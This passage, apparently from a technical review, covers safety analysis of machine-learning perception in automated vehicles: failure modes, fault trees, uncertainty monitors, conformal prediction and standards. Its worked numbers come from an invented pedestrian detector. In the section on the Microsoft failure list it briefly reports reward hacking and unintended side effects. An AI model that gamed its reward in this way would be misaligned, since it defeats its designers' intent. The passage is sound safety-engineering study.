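The table shows which deviations from earlier sections fit each mode. The expected and unexpected variants of a mode share a column, because a deviation that fits one also fits the other.

| Deviation | Accurate (expected or unexpected) | With error (expected or unexpected) | What the modes leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or value | | lane line placed 0.25 m too far away; person in dark clothing missed | |
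| Correct output, wrong for the situation | distance to a removed line; drone banking left | | |
| No output | | | the whole case, since a missing value has no error |
| Late or stale output | correct for the old image | wrong for the present scene | the delay |
| Unstable output | the correct frames | the wrong frames | the order and number of errors |
| Confidence too high | | "other, 0.90" for a person | why the braking logic accepted it |
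| Confidence too low | "pedestrian, 0.62" for a person | | that the system withheld it |

The four modes do not cover a missing output, but a component that produces no output can still contribute to a hazard. In the worksheet that Qi and colleagues made for their underwater vehicle, one deviation is "no action". If the vehicle does nothing, the current makes it difficult to hold a stable path.

Forcing a late label, or a correct label with low confidence, into one of the modes leads to the wrong remedy. For example, "Pedestrian, 0.62" would count as accurate and hazardous, and the recommended response to that mode is to add known dangerous conditions to the training data. The actual problem might be the 0.7 threshold or poor calibration. The four confidence cells describe these cases better because they record whether the output reached its consumer.

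The gap for sequences of outputs matters most for moving systems. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a single missed detection usually does no harm, because the car can brake harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing an obstacle ahead, the car will eventually be too close to stop in time.

Suppose a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of the invented car, which travels at 50 km/h and needs 12.1 metres to stop. With each missed label, the car travels another 1.4 metres before braking. After five misses in a row, it can still stop with about a metre to spare, but after six it hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. The sixth error is the same size as the first, so no threshold on single outputs separates the harmless sequence from the harmful one.

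Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify patterns of errors over time. One example is the total time a detector misses an obstacle during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. They first apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "more" to the vehicle's intended behaviour to identify hazardous behaviours, such as interrupted or insufficient braking. Then they calculate the most general pattern of component errors that would cause each hazardous behaviour. A requirement can then limit how often that pattern may occur, and the pattern can be included in a fault tree.

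Total time missed is only one way to summarize the errors, and it suits some consumers of the model's output better than others. If the braking logic waits for three "pedestrian" labels in a row, the order of the errors matters as well as their total.

### Other classifications

Published classifications sort different things, though they often look like rivals because their entries are called "failure modes". *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 failures that attackers cause and 6 unintended ones. It defines unintended failures as those in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", which is close to the accurate but hazardous modes.

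Two of the six entries fit that definition well. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its stated reward in a way its designers did not want. The other is side effects, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. The remaining four are mostly about ordinary errors and their causes. For example, an agent that learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly, and its behavior was neither formally correct nor safe. One of the four, "incomplete testing", is not an output.

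In *Failure Modes in ML*, a December 2019 message to a mailing list, Pai (2019) objected that many entries in the Microsoft list seemed to be failure modes of the component, while others belonged to its development process and were potential causes of the component's failures. He asked whether it was common to combine the two. The scheme he published with Smith and Denney two months later mostly separates them, with modes that describe outputs and causes listed under each mode. But its distinction between expected and unexpected still involves the development process, since it depends on what the developers saw during validation.

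The half of the Microsoft list that covers attacks marks whether each one compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. A loss of availability can mean that no output arrives, which none of the four modes covers.

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes how a cause, such as unsuitable training data, produces an insufficiency in the model. When a particular input uncovers the insufficiency, the model makes an error, and the system can take an unsafe action if later processing does not compensate. His pedestrian-detection example has separate columns for the error, the insufficiency, the cause, and measures taken during design and operation. In one row, the error is incorrect classification, the insufficiency is unreliable confidence values, and the cause is uncalibrated softmax scores. The remedy is temperature scaling, which the team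 checks with the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate.

Burton's chain needs an error to start, so it has no direct counterpart to an accurate but hazardous output. It does include a safety contract, which can cover some of these outputs:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A is the set of assumptions about the surroundings, M is the learned system and G is what the system guarantees. For the lane estimate, the assumption might be a lane at least 3.6 metres wide and the guarantee an error of at most 0.20 metres. The assumption is false in the narrowed lane, so the contract still holds but no longer protects against the hazard. An accurate but hazardous output is then a sign that the car should have checked an assumption. Burton calls it essential to argue that the requirements themselves are adequate, but leaves that argument out of his paper.

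A guarantee can also cover time and confidence. Burton suggests limiting the number of successive errors and requiring calibrated confidence scores. A contract can therefore include most of what the four modes leave out.

Fault trees traditionally combine the failures of parts. Zeller's *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* adds the functional weaknesses of algorithms, so that one diagram shows how both lead to a system hazard. For example, a missed pedestrian may become dangerous only when the radar has also broken down. A list of modes for one component can't show that combination.

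More recent work tends to address development or the whole product. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies process FMEA to each stage of building a model and provides a template already filled with typical failures and remedies. Its stated aim is to avoid focusing exclusively on the model's performance. For the removed lane markings, such a worksheet would direct the team to the collection of training data. Because it starts from the stages of development, a team that wants to know what the car would do with a wrong estimate still needs another analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) addresses products that contain learned components and proposes using language models to support the safety engineering.

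A team can use several of these classifications together if it records each in its own column. In the removed-markings example, the output is accurate but hazardous, the violated assumption is that every visible line is current, and the development fault is a gap in the training data. Putting all three in one "failure mode" column would count a single problem three times.

### Who has used the four modes

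There is little sign that others have adopted the scheme. In June 2026, Oak Ridge's record of *Hazard contribution modes of machine learning components* (2020) listed two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) cites the paper. Gupta recommended the framework to practitioners, but he ended his summary by asking how far industry follows such practices. Citations are an imperfect measure of adoption because companies rarely publish their hazard worksheets.

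The inventors planned to build templates for the modes into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), a later paper about AdvoCATE, describes its safety cases in terms of threats, the hazards they cause, and the barriers that reduce the risk. The paper's list of safety case components does not include the four modes. Pai has also worked with Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) on how common aircraft architectures affect safety when engineers add learned components, continuing the 2020 paper's discussion of architectural safeguards.

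*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses patterns from AMLAS, a framework for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, to argue that an object detector is safe enough for an automated parking system. The safety argument covers the suitability of the data, the network's design and training, and the test results.

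## Uncertainty estimates as parameters in a hazard analysis

Papers on uncertainty estimation often give safety as their motive, but few explain the connection. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) examines what use such an estimate is to a safety engineer.

An uncertainty estimate can serve as the fault detector in a safety mechanism. When engineers cannot make a component reliable enough, they add a mechanism that detects faults in operation and reacts to them. They list the faults that matter, then design a way to detect each one and a reaction to it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, lists such mechanisms for hardware.

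The list of faults has to be specific. Aravantinos and Schlicht want entries such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car" instead of "bad classification", the kind of term used in machine-learning papers. A fault has either happened or not, so the score matters only in whether it passes a threshold. They would therefore judge an estimate by its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it catches, rather than by what a score of 0.93 means in reality.

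In the invented test of 1,000 labels, 174 were wrong. The 0.7 threshold catches 51 of them, a coverage of 29 per cent. A threshold of 0.9 catches 126, or 72 per cent, but also withholds 274 correct labels.

Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 candidates were pedestrians and that the classifier labelled 60 of them "other". The system accepted 40 of these labels and withheld 20, so its coverage of this fault is 33 per cent. That coverage does not make the invented car safer, because the car drives on whether the label is accepted or withheld. Aravantinos and Schlicht leave the reaction to the system's architects, but the estimate has no safety value until someone has designed a reaction.

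An uncertainty estimate can enter a hazard analysis as a row of the guideword table, a probability in a fault tree, the trigger of a runtime monitor, or a figure in a requirement.

### A row in the guideword table

These three full rows cover the confidence score of the invented classifier. "More" and "less" are relative to a calibrated score, and "unstable" is relative to the same object's score in neighbouring frames.

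| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Detection | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more | "other, 0.90" for a person in the road | few night images in the training data | the braking logic accepts the label and the car drives on | nothing in the score; a radar may report a solid object | brake for any solid object in the path; check calibration separately at night |
| less | "pedestrian, 0.62" for a person in the road | scores too low for small or blurred figures | the system withholds the label and the car drives on | the message lists the withheld candidate | ease off the accelerator; use a lower threshold for "pedestrian" than for "other" |
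| unstable | 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74 in successive frames | a score close to the threshold | a rule that needs three accepted labels in a row starts counting again, so braking comes late | compare successive scores for one object | accept at 0.7, but drop an accepted object only below 0.6 |

Too little confidence can also stop a system. In *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a robot's controller widens its error bound as the uncertainty estimate rises. The robot reached its goal with one method of estimating uncertainty, but with another the bound became so large that the robot deadlocked at the start. Whether such a deadlock is a hazard depends on the robot's location.

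### A probability in a fault tree

The gates in a fault tree show how causes combine to produce the hazard at the top. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough.

Take the top event "the car does not brake for a person in its path", and give the car the radar that triggers the brakes for any solid object. The camera and the radar then both have to fail. Of the 400 pedestrians, the system accepted 40 as "other", a probability of 0.10. If the radar misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and its misses have nothing to do with the camera's, the result is

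0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one pedestrian in 1,000. But the people whom the classifier takes for something else may also be hard for the radar. If the radar misses 20 per cent of those same 40 people, the result is

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

which is twenty times as high. The gate needs the radar's miss rate among the pedestrians that the camera got wrong, and a supplier's data sheet will hardly ever contain that number.

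The two radar figures can't describe the same 400 people. Missing 20 per cent of 40 people means missing eight, which is already 2 per cent of the 400, so the 1 per cent must come from a test on easier cases. If the radar missed only 1 per cent of these 400, it would miss four people. All four could be among the 40, which would make the result 0.01, still ten times the independent figure.

The tree also needs an OR gate on the camera's side, because the car still drives on when the system withholds a label. Suppose the system withheld 50 of the 400 pedestrians' labels, the 20 wrong ones and 30 correct ones. The camera then fails to trigger the brakes for 90 people, a probability of 0.225. Raising the threshold lowers the probability of "accepted as other" and raises the probability of "withheld", and their sum stays the same or grows.

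*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using such figures to calculate a hazard rate and comparing it with a tolerable one. If a person steps in front of the example car once in 200 hours of driving, an error rate of 0.001 gives one failure to brake in 200,000 hours, and 0.02 gives one in 10,000. The paper also proposes using an upper bound on the error rate in the tree instead of the measured rate. For eight failures among 400 people, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.036.

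Kaindl and Kramer hoped to calculate error bounds from learning theory, but conceded that those available at the time differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. Their vision paper does not work through an example system.

Dong and colleagues extend the method for their underwater vehicle. They turn the worksheet row on misclassification into a chain of events that runs from the wrong label through the vehicle's other software to the loss of a safe distance from an asset, such as a pipeline. This chain becomes one path of a fault tree with that loss as its top event. They then try different probabilities for the basic events until the top event's probability is tolerable, and use the resulting value for the classifier as its reliability target.

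The published tree contains no probabilities. Dong and colleagues suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the target, but they found a lack of statistics on it and urge the industry to start collecting them. They work out an argument only for classification, and not for localisation, detection timing or tracking, although a late or badly placed detection can also bring the vehicle too close.

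They do define the classifier's figure with care. It is the probability of misclassification per random input, where "random" means drawn as the vehicle will meet inputs in operation:

λ = Σ P(input x occurs) × [1 if the model misclassifies x, otherwise 0]

The method divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the model errs in each, and weights each cell by how often inputs should fall in it during operation. On a toy problem with two-dimensional points, this gave a mean error rate of 0.004891 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5 per cent confidence. The bound looks far too tight. It equals the mean plus 1.96 times the variance of 0.000004, whereas the usual formula uses the standard deviation, which would put the bound near 0.009. The other two toy problems show the same pattern. A team that used the published bound in a fault tree would be overconfident in its estimate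 of the model's error rate.

### A trigger for a runtime monitor

A monitor turns the estimate into an action, and the simplest trigger is a threshold. The choice of threshold can follow from the consequences. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes to keep a detection if its probability of being real is at least

1 / (1 + λ)

where λ (here unrelated to Dong and colleagues' λ) is the number of false alarms that the user would accept to avoid one missed object. With λ = 9, the threshold is 0.10. The invented classifier's "other, 0.90" leaves a probability of 0.10 for "pedestrian", so under this rule the car would brake for the person it now ignores. It would also brake for many lamp posts. The rule needs a calibrated probability, and the proposal's own evaluation is still at the planning stage.

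The system's behaviour below the threshold matters as much. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) describes a planner that ignores the perception model when the model's uncertainty is too high and treats all possible situations as equally likely. In the invented car, the planner would assume a 50 per cent chance of a pedestrian. A sensible planner would then slow down, whereas the present logic drives on. The paper also includes a version that shifts gradually from the model's output towards equal probabilities as uncertainty grows.

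Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to estimate how often perception confuses one situation with another, and put a confidence interval around each error rate. For example, 40 errors among 400 pedestrians give a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 13 per cent. A "shield" then blocks actions that could be unsafe given those intervals. The shield improved safety over earlier methods in four case studies, but its guarantee holds only if the true rates lie inside the intervals. A change of weather could push a rate outside its interval without any alarm.

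A hazard analysis can also determine the inputs to an uncertainty estimate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* starts from a hazard of an automated parking system, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object. A fault tree traces this hazard to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. These conditions go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, along with uncertainty from the model and the data. While the car is parking, the network combines the measured conditions into a probability of correct behaviour and a variance. Like any guideword table, the method depends on the analysts having thought of the right conditions.

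A monitor can fail by reacting too often. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates its monitor by its safety gain and its effect on availability, and calls for the monitor to intervene only when a misperception is hazardous. A camera mistaking a cloud for a lorry would not count as hazardous.

### A figure in a requirement

A team can also use the fault tree to set a limit on the classifier's errors. Suppose the team tolerates one failure to brake per 1,000 pedestrians and, for simplicity, looks only at accepted errors. If the radar misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, independently of the classifier, the system may accept the label "other" for up to 10 per cent of pedestrians, or 40 in 400. If the radar misses 20 per cent of the people whom the classifier gets wrong, the limit is 0.5 per cent, or two in 400. The second limit is twenty times as strict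 because the radar misses twenty times as many of the people whom the classifier gets wrong.

A requirement of this kind has to specify the fault, the conditions and the confidence with which the team must show that the requirement is met. For example, a test plan can include "at most 0.5 per cent of pedestrians accepted as 'other' at night, with 95 per cent confidence".

### Uncertainty wrappers

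Most uncertainty methods change the network or read its internal scores. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate piece of software round a finished model. It grew out of a distinction between three sources of uncertainty, which *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) sets out:

- **Model fit.** The model makes some errors even on good inputs. Ordinary testing measures this.
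- **Input quality** (or data quality). Rain, darkness or a dirty lens make errors more likely.
- **Scope compliance.** Somebody may be using the model where it was never meant to work. For traffic signs, the wrapper could compare the car's GPS position with the region the developers had in mind.

For input quality, the wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is it raining?" and "is it dark?". Each leaf at the end of the tree is a set of conditions under which the model errs about equally often. In an invented leaf for rain at dusk, 20 of 500 test labels were wrong. The rate is 4 per cent, and the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 5.8 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the car is outside the intended scope, and the team counts every output there as wrong, the wrapper would report

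1 − (1 − 0.058) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.077

The bound covers the error rate of the whole leaf, so a person in dark clothing confidently classified as "other" gets the same 7.7 per cent as an easy lamp post in that leaf. A little more rain can also move an input across a boundary into another leaf and make the estimate jump. The 2022 study is about softening these boundaries.

The bounds for the labels of successive images can be multiplied only if the errors are unrelated. Multiplying three bounds of 5.8 per cent implies that all three labels are wrong in only about 1 in 5,000 cases, but this figure doesn't apply to three frames of the same dark coat, because their errors are closely related. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the wrapper to estimate the uncertainty of the combined result.

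*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names the uncertainty wrapper and conformal prediction as two methods that are external to the model and come with statistical guarantees.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. The invented test illustrates this if we assume every label has the mean score of its band (0.95, 0.75 or 0.55).

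1. For each of the 1,000 test candidates, take 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A correct label scored 0.95 gets 0.05, and a wrong one gets 0.95.
2. Sort these numbers and find the one at the position that the target coverage dictates. For 95 per cent coverage this is the 951st smallest, and its value is 0.75.
3. For a new candidate, report every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

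A candidate scored 0.95 gets one label. A candidate scored 0.75 or 0.55 gets both, "pedestrian or other", which is always correct but gives the braking logic no information. On the test data, 400 sets contain both labels and 600 contain one. Of the single-label sets, 48 are wrong, so overall coverage is 95.2 per cent.

This guarantee holds on average and needs no assumption about the network. It does assume that the new cases come from the same mixture as the calibration data, in no particular order (statisticians call such data exchangeable). All 48 failures fall in the sets with one label, the only sets that are informative to the car, where coverage is 92 per cent. If 32 of the 48 were pedestrians, coverage would be 92 per cent for pedestrians, the hazardous case, and 97.3 per cent for everything else.

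Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, also found uneven coverage, with miss rates that vary with the classifier's confidence. Their method targets cases where a classifier is overconfident and wrong, and it generally improved coverage across classes and subgroups on several image datasets.

No method can remove the problem entirely. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) cites the known result that exact coverage for every input is impossible without assumptions about the data, unless the prediction sets are infinitely large on average. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to keep a robot clear of moving objects, says its guarantee is "not conditional on a scene". Its method does handle missing output well, because a missing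 prediction counts as an infinite error in calibration, and in operation the robot then has to treat the whole plane as possibly occupied.

A team can calibrate each class separately. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved coverage for object detectors with hardly any loss of precision in the intervals. It would work badly in the invented test. Calibrating on the 400 pedestrians alone gives a cut-off of 0.95, so the set includes "pedestrian" whenever its probability is at least 0.05. Every candidate meets that threshold, so the guarantee for pedestrians would hold because the system never rules one out.

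*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) trains a second classifier to find where coverage is poor, by predicting from the input whether the prediction set will contain the true value. If the classifier does better than always predicting the target coverage, coverage is uneven. A hazard analyst can treat the inputs where it predicts that the set will miss the true value as candidates for new worksheet rows.

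The most useful figures for driving come from *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* and its 20 per cent limit on missed objects. Its method takes the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (mean share missed in n calibration images) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.20

| Setting | Share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each kind of weather | 18.8 to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
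| One threshold for all weather, tested in fog | 25.1% | not given |
| Threshold from clear days, tested at night | 28 to 36% | not given |
| Separate thresholds for night conditions | within 20% | 43 to 117 |

In fog, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data. The method also needs an estimate of the weather while driving, but the paper's camera-based estimators failed to identify fog.

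Because of the last term of the formula, n calibration images cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1), even with no misses. The foul-weather collection has 1,027 images of four kinds of weather, and half of each kind were used for calibration. The roughly 130 calibration images for each kind therefore cannot support a limit below about 0.8 per cent. This minimum is higher if the detector misses some objects at every threshold.

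### Statistical distance monitors

A distance monitor compares the inputs the system now receives with the training data, rather than checking single outputs, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. SafeML is the best-known family of such monitors. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two data sets. If 20 per cent of the training images and 70 per cent of tonight's images fall below a certain brightness, and the gap is nowhere larger, the distance is 0.5.

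In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos et al., 2023), the monitor collects inputs until it has enough to calculate a reliable distance, then compares that distance with a threshold. If the distance is too large, the system takes some other action, such as calling an operator. On synthetic driving data, an earlier method estimated that 120 samples were needed, and the paper's own method, which makes fewer assumptions, estimated 140. At ten images a second, the hypothetical car would take 14 seconds to collect 140 images and would travel almost 200 metres while doing so. The monitor could warn that night has fallen, but it would be too slow to warn about a person crossing the road.

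SafeML relies on an observed tendency for accuracy to fall as the distance grows, so it gives no guarantee about any output. Farhad and colleagues fit a curve to batches of deliberately corrupted images to convert a distance into an expected error rate between 0 and 1. They suggest that this rate could be an input to the scope part of an uncertainty wrapper.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* demonstrates this estimate, using 1,500 batches of 50 images for calibration. The table gives the range over ten batches from each collection.

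| Model and familiar data | Estimate on familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Estimate on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.00 to 0.11 | house numbers | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| People in everyday photographs | 0.01 to 0.15 | German street scenes | 0.43 to 0.47 |

The monitor separates the collections cleanly, but house numbers are easy to tell from traffic signs. The street scenes are closer to a real change of surroundings, and their estimate of 0.45 means that the detector should get nearly half of them wrong. Fraunhofer IESE doesn't compare this estimate with the detector's actual errors on those scenes, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is right.

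### Can an estimate carry a safety claim?

A safety case that relies on an uncertainty estimate usually contains a hidden AND gate, in which the classifier must be wrong and the estimate must fail to reveal it. As with the camera and the radar, these two failures can share a cause. Farhad and colleagues point out that a model's own confidence comes from the same training data as its outputs and is prone to the same noise and biases.

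In the invented test, 4.8 per cent of all labels are wrong but accepted at a threshold of 0.9. On the road, one candidate in ten might be of a kind absent from the training data. If the classifier mislabels half of these and scores 80 per cent of those errors above the threshold, accepted errors rise to 8.3 per cent of all labels (0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 80), and nearly half of them come from the unfamiliar candidates.

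A monitor that looks only at inputs may still depend on the network it checks. Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration, for example, measures distances between features taken from the network's second-to-last layer, so it would barely register a difference that the network has learned to ignore. The radar is better evidence because it uses a different physical signal.

Dataset shift also violates the assumption behind the conformal guarantee. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that guarantees may not hold under shift. The threshold from clear days was supposed to miss at most 20 per cent of objects, but it missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Some versions of the theory cover shifted data, but their bounds depend on how far apart the calibration and deployment distributions are, which is unknown in practice.

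Then there is the amount of data. If the true rate of accepted errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean test solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A test of 400 pedestrians with no accepted errors supports a claim that the accepted-error rate is below about 0.75 per cent. Supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no accepted errors, or about 47,000 with one. The trials have to be separate pedestrians, not successive frames. The team needs the full number for each condition the claim covers, so a claim for day, night, rain and fog takes about 120,000 trials with no accepted errors.

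Conformal guarantees pay a similar price, because a single calibration set may happen to be too easy. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) corrects for this by raising the target coverage by

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of calibration examples and β the permitted chance that the set misleads. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.05 the correction is 0.039, so a team that wants 95 per cent coverage must calibrate for 98.9. For 99.9 per cent coverage the correction has to be below 0.001, which takes about 1.5 million examples. The formula is simple and loose for rare errors, and a sharper one would need fewer, but not few.

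Retraining a model restarts the count of trials. Kaindl and Kramer note that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a method for estimating software failure rates from past use, but that it applies only to exactly the same software. A car maker that updates its network every month could not collect 30,000 trials on one version unless it tested on recorded data, which would have to represent the roads its cars drive on.

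### How far to trust a measured rate

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, treat the measured rate as uncertain. They trained a network on German traffic signs for a function that hands control back to the driver at roadworks. The network recognised 470 of 480 roadworks signs, a recall of 98 per cent.

Herd and Burton use Subjective Logic, a calculus in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). For the 480 signs, these are 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true recall. The lower end of this distribution is 95.6 per cent, which they suggest using instead of 98 per cent.

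They then discount this opinion by a second opinion, about the network's calibration. The rule multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust in the calibration and moves the rest to uncertainty. Uncertainty roughly doubles, as if the test had contained only half as many signs, and the lower end falls to 94 per cent. A third discount covers gaps in the test data. The lower end would be 91 per cent if the data covered 99 per cent of the combinations of weather, light and road surface in the specification, and 70 per cent if they covered 90 per cent.

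| Evidence taken into account | Recall that a cautious team would assume |
|---|---|
| The test result alone | 98% |
| Number of signs | 95.6% |
| Number of signs and calibration | 94% |
| The same, with 99% data coverage | 91% |
| The same, with 90% data coverage | 70% |

The direction is surely right, but the figures are less reliable. Herd and Burton call 95.6 to 99.1 per cent a 95 per cent interval, but the counts give 96.2 to 98.9 per cent at that level. The printed range matches a 99 per cent interval, so the error is on the cautious side.

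The discount for calibration is harder to justify. Recall is the share of signs that got the right label, and calibration can change without changing any labels, for example through temperature scaling. Poor calibration would matter if the system withheld low-scoring labels, but then the team should count the withheld signs directly. The steep fall with data coverage comes from the same rule, which treats a missing combination as total ignorance about that share of the evidence. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work has to show how well these distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

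Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply the method to safety requirements in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*. Their motivation is that it is often unclear how machine-learning metrics relate to a safety requirement, how to choose a target value, and how confident one can be in the result.

### What standards ask for

The older standards mostly don't supply the missing targets for software, because they don't use probabilities for it. According to Kaindl and Kramer, ISO 26262 includes no explicit estimate of software failure probabilities, and the software part of IEC 61508 does not require one. Both standards rely on the rigour of the development process, with stricter methods for higher integrity levels.

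Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that the same software given the same input fails in the same way, so an engineer who finds a fault should fix it, and there is little sense in counting its occurrences. They argue that neural networks are different in practice. Shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image may change the output, and nobody can predict which shift will do so. They compare this with hardware, which also fails for definite physical reasons that engineers can't observe.

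Khlaaf's objection that software failures are systematic still has force. Under the analogy, a network has a failure rate only for a given mixture of inputs, and that rate differs from road to road. Hardware failure rates also vary with temperature, but engineers have tables for that, whereas no one has such a table for a pedestrian detector in an unfamiliar city.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car standards to AI components. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs as well as by faults, so its scope includes a confident wrong label from a component that has no fault. Developers who follow it are expected to derive safety requirements for the AI component and support them with an assurance argument. The rows, probabilities and limits described above could be used in both.

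*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) addresses safety after release. It connects UL 4600 and BSI PAS 1881, two documents on automated vehicles, with safety performance indicators, which are field measurements that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds, preferably before anyone is hurt. The paper derives these indicators from the doubts about each claim and demonstrates the approach on a function that assists at construction zones.

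For the invented car, a good indicator would be how often the radar triggers the brakes for an object that the classifier had confidently called "other". If that rate climbs, the 0.10 in the fault tree is out of date. The team can't check the 20 per cent from the same records, because when the radar also misses the person, the car drives on and logs nothing unusual. To estimate that figure, the team needs a third source, such as near-miss reports or human review of the recorded video.
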